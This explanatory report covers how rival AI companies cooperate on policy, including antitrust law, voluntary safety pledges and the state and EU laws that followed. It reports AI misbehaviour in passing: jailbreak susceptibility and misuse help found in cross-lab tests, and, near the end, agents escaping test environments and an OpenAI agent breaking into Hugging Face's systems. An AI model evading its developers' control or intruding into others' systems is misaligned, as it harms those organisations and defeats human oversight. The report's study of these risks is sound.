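# Joint policy work between competing AI companies and its effect on regulation

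## Why competing AI companies work together on policy, and what the law allows

Frontier AI companies, or labs, develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google, whose Google DeepMind laboratory makes Gemini; Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, which makes Grok; and Meta. Microsoft and Amazon also build models, and they rent computing power to several of the others. These companies compete hard for customers and researchers, but since 2023 they have also worked together to influence how governments regulate them.

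Joint policy work means anything competing companies do together to shape public rules, or the standards those rules rely on. Its effect on regulation is disputed. Governments often adopt something close to what the companies proposed, but officials, academics and campaigners may have proposed the same thing earlier, so the resemblance alone does not show who influenced whom.

### Forms of joint work

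The most permanent form of joint policy work is a standing body, such as the Frontier Model Forum, the non-profit that four companies announced in 2023. Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, the joint launch text, lists collaboration with policymakers among its core objectives. Companies also sign common pledges, which are usually voluntary and not enforced by law. They answer government consultations through a shared body, so that an agency receives one agreed text instead of several conflicting ones. They write technical standards together, and a regulator who needs a working definition of "secure" may well borrow an existing one. They also appear with ministers at summits and issue joint statements, some in the companies' names and some in the names of senior staff.

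Rivals can also cooperate on technical work without lobbying any government. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on models the other had already released, and both relaxed some outer safeguards so that the tests could run (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI compared Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 with four of its own models. The Claude models followed developers' instructions well when users pushed against them, but were less resistant than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat a model's safety training. On tests of whether models invent facts, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time, while o3 and o4-mini answered more often and made more things up. Anthropic's tests showed that o3 was the most robust of OpenAI's models and that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more likely to help with misuse such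 as drug synthesis, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025). OpenAI warned against sweeping conclusions because each company knew its own models better and had barely adjusted its tests.

Joint safety testing overlaps with policy work. OpenAI wanted the exercise to show how labs can collaborate on safety, and it named CAISI, the US Commerce Department's centre for AI standards and testing, and its British counterpart as places where such tests could become more standardised. A test that two rivals have tried on each other's models is a natural candidate for a standard, and later perhaps for a rule. The exercise covered only public models, and *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests that fear of regulators may be why. Nicholas Felstead, a lawyer at the Center for Law & AI Risk, has written more than most on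 this question.

### Why rivals would want rules

Companies and safety researchers most often explain cooperation on policy by pointing to the race between labs. Testing a model takes time, which a less careful rival can spend selling. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, describes a 2023 open letter in which the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, asked every lab to pause training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no lab paused, because none could be confident that the others would follow.

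A game between two companies shows the mechanism. The numbers are illustrative, and a higher number is better for the company that gets it.

| | B tests its model | B skips testing |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests its model** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **A skips testing** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B tests, A gets 3 points by testing and 4 by skipping. If B skips, A gets 1 by testing and 2 by skipping. A gets one more point by skipping in either case, so A skips. B reasons the same way, so both get 2 when they could have had 3 each by testing. Promising to test doesn't change this, because each would still get one more point by breaking the promise.

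Suppose that any company that skips testing must pay a penalty *p*. Skipping is then worth 4 − *p* against a rival that tests and 2 − *p* against a rival that skips. Testing is better in the first case when 3 > 4 − *p* and in the second when 1 > 2 − *p*. Both conditions reduce to *p* > 1, so a penalty above 1 makes testing the better choice whatever the rival does. With a penalty of 1.5, for example, skipping brings 2.5 instead of 3 if the rival tests, and 0.5 instead of 1 if the rival skips. Both companies then test and get 3 each without paying the penalty, so a company can sincerely lobby for a law that might fine it.

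If inspectors catch only one offender in four, the fine has to exceed 4 for the expected penalty to exceed 1. The rule also doesn't change the choices of a lab beyond its reach, such as one in another country.

The same table also describes a cartel. The four payoffs still fit if "test" becomes "keep the price high" and "skip" becomes "undercut", because each firm gains by cheating, but both do better if something stops them both from cheating. The table includes only the companies' payoffs, not the public's. Whether mutual restraint is a public good or a conspiracy depends on who benefits from it, and much of the legal argument below is about who benefits.

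A company that sells one model everywhere also has a motive to seek uniform rules, so that it only has to comply once. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, welcomed the idea of a federal framework with "consistent safety requirements" in September 2026, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). In the United States, companies that want uniform rules are usually also interested in preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law. Companies also want to be trusted. When the Frontier Model Forum began, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said that companies had a responsibility to keep AI safe, secure and under human control. Such an assurance is more convincing when rivals give it together, and an accident at one company can damage confidence in all of them. A pledge can also forestall stricter law by giving legislators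 a reason to wait. Companies do not advertise that motive, so outsiders mostly have to infer it from the timing.

Critics suspect that large companies want rules because rules hurt small ones. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said in September 2026 that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek antitrust exemptions while lobbying for new regulation. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reported this as the first public sign of the Trump administration's view, although Ferguson was speaking personally. The administration later called the companies' bid for an exemption "moat-digging", according to the Law360 headline *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, from the business slang "moat", meaning whatever keeps competitors out.

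This worry is called regulatory capture, which means that rules come to serve the regulated firms rather than the public. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that regulation normally turns out this way. One way it can happen is through fixed costs. Suppose, again purely as an illustration, that a rule requires audits and staff costing $20 million a year, whatever the size of the company. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company with $20 billion in revenue, but 20% for one with $100 million, which may well exceed its entire profit. If the rule drives a few such small companies out, the large one may recover several times its $20 million in extra sales, and it would then gain from the rule even if the rule made nobody safer. An exemption for small firms weakens this effect. If the rule applied only to companies with at least $500 million in revenue, it would cost any covered company at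 most 4% of its revenue.

Regulatory capture can also happen when regulators rely on companies for knowledge. Officials who write rules for frontier models depend on the few companies that have built such models for both facts and vocabulary.

A company can have more than one of these motives, and a single rule can serve more than one. A testing law could end the race shown in the table and also shut out a small competitor, and a large lab that sincerely wants the testing has no commercial reason to object to losing that competitor. The details of a proposal (who it covers, who pays, who writes the tests) are therefore better evidence than its supporters' stated reasons.

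### What antitrust law allows

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 outlaws every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, explains how US courts apply it. They treat agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output as illegal *per se*, which means that no justification counts. Most other agreements come under the rule of reason, where a court weighs the benefits to competition against the harms. The Justice Department, the FTC, state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can all bring civil cases, and a private plaintiff who wins can collect three times the loss.

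US antitrust law allows competitors to jointly ask the government for a rule, even one that would hurt their rivals. This is the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, named after two Supreme Court cases. In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), railroads had run a publicity campaign for laws against the trucking industry, partly through groups that posed as independent. The Court held that the Sherman Act does not apply to joint attempts to persuade a legislature or the executive. *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965) confirmed that this holds even if the aim is to eliminate competition. The doctrine does not protect sham petitions, such as baseless lawsuits that a company files to wear down a rival rather than to win.

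A joint comment to an agency or a joint request for an antitrust exemption therefore carries little antitrust risk, and Ferguson's suspicion is a political obstacle rather than a legal one. Fortune reported that four consumers who sued the labs in September 2026 told the court they do not object to the companies asking Congress, the White House or an agency for regulation or an exemption.

Joint work on technical standards has less legal protection than lobbying, because companies can write standards without government involvement. In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel conduit had recruited 230 people to join the private association behind the National Electrical Code and vote against approving plastic conduit, which lost by four votes. The steel makers argued that this was in effect lobbying, since many states and cities adopt the code as law. The Supreme Court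 disagreed and denied them the antitrust protection that lobbying receives. Companies that fill a standards committee with their supporters can therefore face antitrust liability even if a legislature later adopts the standard.

Courts judge ordinary standard-setting under the rule of reason, and a statute confirms this. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993, which Congress extended to standards development organisations in 2004, bars *per se* treatment of their standards work and of contractual research ventures. Organisations and ventures that notify the agencies can also limit any damages to the actual loss. However, the 2004 extension does not cover the companies that take part in a standards organisation, and the Act excludes agreements that restrict the marketing or supply of a product.

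Companies say they are most uncertain about sharing information. They can probably swap test methods or news of a security flaw lawfully, but swapping release dates or pricing plans is legally risky because it helps rivals coordinate without agreeing to. *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026), by the Washington technology think tank ITIF, proposes drawing the line by type of data, with wider safe harbours for aggregated, anonymised or old figures. In December 2024, the two agencies withdrew their guidelines on such questions, which dated from 2000. Older "safety zones" for information exchange are also gone. The agencies advised businesses to read the statutes and case law instead, but American Action Forum's *AI, Algorithmic Pricing, and Information Exchanges* points out that many firms lack the expertise to do so.

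The uncertainty has held back cooperation against distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. US labs accuse Chinese labs of distilling their models on an industrial scale. Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, testified that its members had talked cautiously about how to identify distillation but "have not had a conversation about how to counter it". Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* reports this testimony and describes the precedent that reformers like best. In 2014 the two agencies declared that antitrust law should not stop companies from sharing information about cyber threats. Companies still hesitated, because a statement by federal agencies does not bind private plaintiffs, and in 2015 Congress wrote an antitrust exemption into the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act.

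On 23 February 2026 the agencies opened an inquiry into new guidance on collaboration between competitors (Arnold & Porter, *Antitrust Agency Insights*, 2026). The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, used the inquiry to ask for safe harbours covering AI safety and cybersecurity. Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, thinks the whole debate overstates the problem. His *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* argues that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than talk of a waiver suggests. Felstead partly agrees, saying that most joint testing and incident-sharing would probably survive a legal challenge, but that a cautious company lawyer may still say no.

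### Agreements to delay a product

An agreement between labs to delay a product can carry antitrust risk. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023 that labs should pause work when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and they described four ways to arrange it. Felstead assesses the antitrust risk of each. If each lab decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement and so little risk. If the labs sign a contract to pause whenever one of their models fails, a court could well treat the contract as a bare restriction of output and condemn it *per se*. If each lab contracts separately with the same auditor, the arrangement is easier to defend, though one company's failed test still delays another company's product. If a law requires the pause, labs that comply break no antitrust rule.

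Felstead notes that the features that make a pause work, namely commitment, notice, verification and a penalty for defecting, are also what a plaintiff needs to prove an agreement. Companies therefore run a serious risk if they write the penalty into a contract among themselves, but almost none if they ask Congress to write it into law. This gives even a lab motivated only by safety a strong reason to lobby.

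AI companies cannot count on safety as a defence to an antitrust claim. In the leading case, *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap engineering endangers the public. The Supreme Court rejected this argument as a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". A court might treat frontier AI more leniently, since the worst harms would fall on people who never bought anything from a lab.

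The four consumers brought these questions to a federal court in California on 18 September 2026, when they filed *Buist v. Anthropic PBC* against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. Six days earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published an essay calling for a coordinated slowdown, and the heads of the other three companies had responded favourably. The plaintiffs allege an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports no internal documents or confidential witnesses in the filing. Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need a narrow waiver from the government, and the plaintiffs treat that remark as proof that the companies knew the legal risk. They do not object to a lab slowing down alone, but they do object to rivals who "substitute collective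 restraint for individual accountability", as quoted in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026).

The weak point of the case is that executives do not make a contract by praising the same essay. The best evidence for it is probably a remark by OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, who confirmed that for several weeks OpenAI had been cooperating with Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The case depends heavily on what that work was.

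A U.S. Senate bill from July 2026, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), would exempt some cooperation between AI companies from antitrust law. Companies could share information in good faith about covered risks, which include weapons development, theft by hostile states and loss of human control over an AI system. They could also agree to delay or limit development or release if they first notified the Justice Department in writing. They would have to prove that reducing a covered risk was their "exclusive purpose", and the Attorney General could still stop a delay that seemed likely to increase the risk overall. The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026), from Senator Adam Schiff's office, stresses that price-fixing and market allocation would stay illegal. In the bill itself, however, those prohibitions are attached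 to information-sharing, and the main safeguard for delays is the purpose test. The notices would be exempt from public disclosure, so customers might never learn that their suppliers had agreed to a delay.

Most of the antitrust experts who contributed to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) in November rejected a broad antitrust exemption, though many wanted agency guidance. One pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the labs' request a ruse.

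### How to test for influence

Lobbying together is lawful, then, but that leaves open whether it works. Four checks help.

The simplest way to check whether companies' joint policy work influenced a rule is to compare the texts. Shared phrases such as "risk-based approach" are too common to be good evidence, but an unusual definition, an odd number or a copied mistake is much more telling. The order of events also matters, because a company's proposal cannot have shaped a rule that officials had already drafted. The strongest case is a draft without the idea, followed by a joint comment that proposes it and a final version that includes it. Researchers then need to look for other sources, since an agency may have taken the idea from an older statute, academics or a foreign regulator, and companies often borrow from governments too. The last and hardest step is to consider what would have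 happened without the joint work. This matters most when the companies wanted a rule dropped, because a missing clause leaves no text to compare.

The July bill is a fair test of industry influence. Anthropic had asked a US agency for guidance on safety coordination in 2024, so the order of events is consistent with such influence. Google endorsed the bill and praised its "clear rules of the road" in a release carried by Capitol Releases. But the bill's key phrase, that certain conduct "shall not be considered a violation" of antitrust law, comes from the cybersecurity act of 2015. In Just Security, people from the Law Reform Institute also state that they drew up their own proposal the year before and gave the sponsors' offices input on the bill. The documented sources of the bill are therefore the institute and the older statute. The AI companies' complaints probably helped to put the problem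 on the agenda, but the public evidence does not show whether the sponsors would have acted without them.

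## The joint pledges of 2023 and 2024 and the laws that followed

In July 2023, when the United States had no law on frontier models, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight joint promises to the White House. In May 2024, a larger group promised the British and South Korean governments that each member would publish a safety framework explaining which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. California and New York have since turned that promise into law, and the EU expects much the same of companies that sign its code of practice.

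### The White House commitments of 2023

The companies promised to red-team their models, which means having testers attack a model to find out what harm it can do. They agreed to share information about dangers with each other and with governments, and to protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. They also promised to reward outsiders who report flaws, make AI-generated audio and images recognisable, and publish a report on each significant new model. Finally, they made broad promises to research risks to society, such as bias, and to use AI against problems like cancer and climate change.

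In the full text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), promises about particular models applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, which excluded GPT-4 and Claude 2. The text provided for no monitor and no penalty. The companies intended the promises to last "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force", and the White House called them only a first step towards binding obligations. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine wrote in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) that the promises "may be used as a framework for future government action".

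Little is public about how the two sides negotiated. Fortune (2023) reported that the administration had "brokered" the safeguards, and that some of them called for outside oversight without specifying who would do the auditing. "Brokered" suggests that officials took the lead and the companies bargained, but it is hard to tell who proposed what without the drafts. Some of the promises can't have required much change. Companies already had strong commercial reasons to guard their model weights, which the text calls "core intellectual property". Another promise was to set up or join a forum for shared safety standards, and four of the seven signers announced the Frontier Model Forum that same month.

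Eight more companies, including IBM, Nvidia and Palantir, signed in September 2023. Apple followed in July 2024. For the September group, the White House changed the pledges to cover any model stronger than the signer's own previous best. Under the July 2023 wording, a smaller developer that stayed behind the leaders might never have had a model in scope.

### The Seoul commitments of 2024

The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024, at the AI Seoul Summit. Sixteen companies signed, including all seven of the original White House signers. The others included Elon Musk's xAI, Mistral from France, Samsung from South Korea, G42 from the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu.ai from China. By February 2025 the British government had added more names to its *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), bringing the total to 20.

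Part of the Seoul text clearly comes from the White House text, though both are pledges rather than laws. They share the unusual phrase "cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards to protect proprietary and unreleased model weights", and the rest of the Seoul list of good practices follows the White House promises in nearly the same order and wording.

The new part was the safety framework. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an unofficial copy of the full text, sets out what a signer has to do. The company assesses a model's risks before release and, where appropriate, before and during training. It sets thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless reduced, and explains how it chose them. It describes the safeguards that will keep the risk below each threshold, and the process it will follow if a model reaches one. It promises "not to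 develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguard is good enough.

One possible threshold is that a model can guide an untrained person through making a known biological weapon. A company that adopted this threshold would test each new model against it. If a model reached the threshold, the company would have to add safeguards that brought the risk back down, or withhold the model. The company chooses the threshold, with "input from trusted actors" such as its home government. The text does not specify any danger that a framework must cover.

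Some companies already had policies of this type before the Seoul summit. Anthropic had published one in September 2023. In the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), OpenAI's Anna Makanju compared the Seoul commitments to the Preparedness Framework, which her company had adopted in 2023. The Washington think tank CSIS compared the Seoul text with eight other frontier AI frameworks, bills and proposals. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* suggests that the text "likely reflects an iterative negotiation process" with the companies in the weeks before the summit. On this evidence, governments in Seoul persuaded a wider group of companies to adopt a practice of the leading labs.

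### Whether the companies kept their promises

The most careful study, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), splits the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each an excerpt from the text. A company got a point if public documents it had released by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 75.6% of them and settled the rest with their co-authors.

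The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, ahead of Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (67% each). Apple came last with 13%, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

The companies did worst on securing model weights, averaging 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. The next lowest average was 34%, for rewarding outsiders who report flaws. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements with the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed CAISI. Some high scores are less impressive than they look. The average for labelling AI-generated material was 92%, but companies that make no audio or images got those points automatically. Every company reported what its models can do, which also helps advertise them.

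A zero in this study means that the researchers found no public evidence, and the companies had promised to publish only some of the information. Companies have the strongest selfish reason to keep their promise on weight security, but also the best reason to keep quiet about it. The 17% is therefore probably a better measure of disclosure than of security. Wang and colleagues accept that full openness about security could undermine it, but point out that at least one company met each of the weight security indicators, so the others could have disclosed more.

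The study also can't show that signing changed what anyone did. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places and averaged 74%, against 41% for everyone else. Membership largely decided one indicator, but that accounts for only 3.3 points of the gap. More likely, large labs with safety teams tend both to join such bodies and to publish more. The July 2023 signers averaged 69%, against 45% for the September group, and the researchers similarly suspect that the text suited the way the July signers already worked.

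There is less evidence about the Seoul pledges. In March 2025, METR (2025), a non-profit that tests frontier models, examined nine newly published safety policies for components it had found in earlier ones, such as capability thresholds, security for weights, safeguards on release and conditions for halting a release. IBM and Samsung had published similar documents in response to the Seoul promise. So a good number of signers did produce a document, though that does not show the documents were good. CSIS cites a Project Midas tracker that gave Anthropic a B– and other leading labs a C or worse. It also cites a 2025 index in which the Future of Life Institute found that only three of seven firms reported substantive testing for dangers such as bioterrorism. Grades like these depend heavily on the grader, so they deserve less weight than the 480 documented scores.

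Companies seem to have been slower to keep a promise that required giving outsiders access to their systems. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, four developers agreed to open their systems to testing before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024).

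### The safety framework becomes law

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, assess and reduce their risks, report incidents and keep the models secure. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) sets out these duties in more detail. Signing is voluntary, but the code gives companies a recognised way to comply with the Act. Signatories must write a Safety and Security Framework, and the code is far more specific about its contents than the Seoul pledge was. The Seoul signers agreed to assign "roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources". The code distinguishes four responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The resources it lists include staff, money, information and computing power, as the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*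 (2026) explains.

In 2024, California State Senator Scott Wiener's bill SB 1047 would have required developers to have a safety protocol and the ability to shut a model down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and commissioned a report from a group of academics. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommended an approach it called "trust but verify". Wiener then wrote a lighter bill, SB 53, based on that approach, and Newsom signed it in September 2025. Before SB 53, frontier AI governance "largely rested on voluntary commitments", according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* The law requires each large developer to write and publish a framework, with penalties for violations.

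New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition of changes, because she thought it would "impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). She signed the final version on 27 March 2026. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes its framework duties and its definition of "catastrophic risk" as copied from California's law.

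| | Seoul (2024) | EU Code (2025) | California SB 53 (2025) | New York RAISE Act (final text, 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Models covered** | Frontier models of companies that sign | Above 10²⁵ training operations, or chosen by the EU's AI Office | Above 10²⁶ operations; main duties only for developers with over $500 million in revenue | As in California |
| **Dangers covered** | "Severe risks", which each company defines | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, large-scale manipulation and others | Weapons, cyberattacks and serious crimes without human oversight, loss of control | As in California |
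| **Outside evaluators** | Company explains their role, if any | Required, with exceptions | Optional; company discloses whether it used them | Optional; company discloses whether it used them |
| **Incident reports** | None | Within 2 to 15 days, by severity | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | Within 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in danger |
| **Penalties** | None | Under the AI Act, up to 3% of world turnover or €15 million | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeats |
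| **Status in December 2026** | Voluntary | Commission has enforced the Act's model rules since 2 August 2026 | In force since January 2026 | In force from 1 January 2027 |

All three regimes kept the central feature of the Seoul promise, which is that the company writes its own framework. They tightened it with incident reports, a list of dangers the framework must address, and financial penalties. The EU and California also protect whistleblowers, whom the Seoul text does not mention. New York's legislators first included such protection but later removed it.

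The American laws leave out the promise not to develop or release a model whose risks the company cannot control. New York's original bill came closest to enacting it, since it would have barred some risky releases (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), but the final law has no such ban. The EU code keeps a version of the promise, under which signatories go ahead only if they judge the risk acceptable.

In California and New York the promise can still bind a company indirectly. If a developer's framework commits it to withholding any model that passes a certain bioweapons test, and it releases such a model anyway, the state can fine it for breaking its own framework. But the developer can avoid this by first publishing a new framework without that commitment. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) makes the same point. It also argues that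 under SB 53 a company could write that it does "essentially nothing" about these risks because it considers them unimportant, and that the law does not require a company to reduce a catastrophic risk it finds in a model already on the market.

European regulators have more power, since the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Three weeks after these powers began, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). But the companies still decide much of what "safe" means and when they have tested enough. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that the office is therefore enforcing definitions over which it has little power, and proposes a public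 taxonomy that would make companies' choices visible. The office is also small, and its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began.

New York has only begun to implement the RAISE Act. Hochul announced the first full-time hire for the state's new AI office in September 2026, and the office opened registration for developers on 10 November. A week later the state's attorney general, Letitia James, announced a separate unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Incident reports will go to the state but not to the public, because the Act exempts them from public records law.

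### Template or substitute

On one reading, the pledges gave lawmakers a template for legislation. The labs wrote the first frameworks in 2023, 16 companies promised to produce them in 2024, and California required them in 2025. The findings at the start of California's law, SB 53, describe publishing frameworks as an existing industry best practice that not every developer follows reliably. CSIS concludes more generally that the most demanding state proposals failed, while modest ones that "mirror industrial practice" became law.

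Seoul itself, however, was probably not the source of the idea. Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, three months before the summit, and the bill already called for a written safety protocol. He could have got this from the labs' own policies of 2023. The laws' distinctive numbers also come from elsewhere. The threshold of 10²⁶ operations goes back to President Biden's executive order of October 2023. The laws define a catastrophe as more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. Neither pledge contains those figures, which New York took from California.

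The same people also worked on several of the texts. Rishi Bommasani, who helped score the White House signers, was a vice-chair of the EU code's working group on transparency and co-wrote the California report. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar praised the Seoul commitments in the British government's announcement, then co-led the California report, and now works at Anthropic. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, welcomed the Seoul commitments but wanted regulation as well. He supported SB 1047 and later chaired an EU working group on reducing risk. CSIS calls the result coevolution, with companies, academics and campaigners contributing to all the texts at roughly the same time.

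The labs' practice of publishing frameworks probably mattered more than their joint pledge. The pledge spread the practice to other companies, and it must have made a legal duty harder to oppose, because a company that had promised in Seoul to publish a framework could hardly call the idea unworkable when California sought to require one.

Critics of voluntary commitments suspect that they delay law, and one reply from the British technology department is fairly direct evidence that they do. When Computer Weekly asked when it would push for mandatory commitments, the department said the agreements reached in Seoul "speak for themselves". But in the United States, the Seoul pledge did not stop California's legislature from passing SB 1047 three months later. Newsom vetoed the bill, and in his veto message he objected that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false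 sense of security". He did not rest his case there on the companies' promises. Congress has passed no equivalent, but the Trump administration's opposition to AI regulation is enough to explain that.

The bills got weaker on their way to becoming law. The later bills left out SB 1047's shutdown requirement. In July 2025, SB 53 gained a requirement to hire outside evaluators, but lost it before Newsom signed the bill. New York dropped a similar requirement after fierce opposition. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening of SB 53 to industry lobbying, which was separate from the pledges. In the Seoul text, companies promised to do more about halting a dangerous model than either state law requires.

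The pledges may still have lowered expectations by making a published framework look like enough. Supporters of the lighter laws reply that it is enough for now. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) defends SB 53 as a way to collect evidence for better rules later. That defence depends on those rules being passed, and there are some signs that they will be. Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315, which takes effect in 2027 and makes outside evaluation compulsory. Spangler (2026) reported in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* that Hochul has said New York could also require an AI "kill switch". If more states follow, the published framework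 will have been a first step towards stricter rules.

### Agents and loss of control

The White House text of 2023 covered risks closely related to AI agents, which are systems that use tools to pursue a goal over many steps with limited supervision. It called for red-teamers to give significant attention to "system interaction and tool use", including the ability to control physical systems, and to whether a model could copy itself. Wang and colleagues found that only OpenAI and Anthropic could show testing that covered all the listed risks. The Seoul text mentions neither agents nor loss of control.

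The laws go further than the Seoul pledges on loss of control. Under both SB 53 and the RAISE Act, a catastrophic risk can arise from a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user", or from a model carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime with no meaningful human oversight. Of the state bills CSIS compared, SB 53 was the first to include loss of control. The California report, written by academics, had found growing evidence for such concerns, so it is a more plausible source for this clause than the companies' pledges.

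These clauses cover only extreme cases. In July 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. SB 53 did not cover the break-in, and Wiener considers that gap a mistake, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). New York's law probably has the same gap. It counts loss of control as a reportable incident only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury (Bot Mutiny, *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters*, 2026), and its separate category of catastrophic risk starts at more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. An agent that steals data from another company without hurting anyone would normally fall below both thresholds. The EU code is stricter because it counts a serious cybersecurity breach as an incident in itself, to be reported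 within five days.

The state laws also apply only to companies that develop frontier models. A business that connects an agent to its email and payment systems has no duties under either law.

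## The Frontier Model Forum and US guidance on the security of AI agents

In January 2026, CAISI asked the public for advice on securing AI agents. The Frontier Model Forum answered in March on behalf of six large AI developers and published a fuller brief in June. Over the summer, several of those developers disclosed that agents had escaped from test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. In October, CAISI and two other US agencies published voluntary practices for handling such incidents. The practices resemble the Forum's advice in several places, though most of the resemblance has a simpler explanation than lobbying.

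### Who runs the Forum and what it produces

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined a year later. In May 2026 these six were still its only members. They fund the Forum, and the joint launch text provided for an executive board and a working group to lead it. Only organisations that develop and deploy frontier models can join, so a bank or hospital that just uses AI agents cannot, although much of the Forum's advice on agents concerns what such users should do.

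The Forum draws on experts at its member companies to publish issue briefs and answer government consultations. It also runs a private channel between these companies. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes a voluntary agreement that the members signed in March 2025. The agreement covers flaws in models, such as jailbreaks; threats, such as a group trying to steal or manipulate a model; and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons. For example, if Meta finds a jailbreak that works on its model, it can warn the other five members. They may use the warning to test and repair their models, but not to win customers from Meta.

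Antitrust law is one reason the scope is so narrow. Competitors can't safely discuss release dates and prices, which fall outside all three categories. The Forum also set up legal and technical safeguards for the exchange. It says the first year led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms" but gives no examples, so outsiders can't tell how much the members share. The Forum wants to bring in other frontier companies and is exploring what it could appropriately share with governments.

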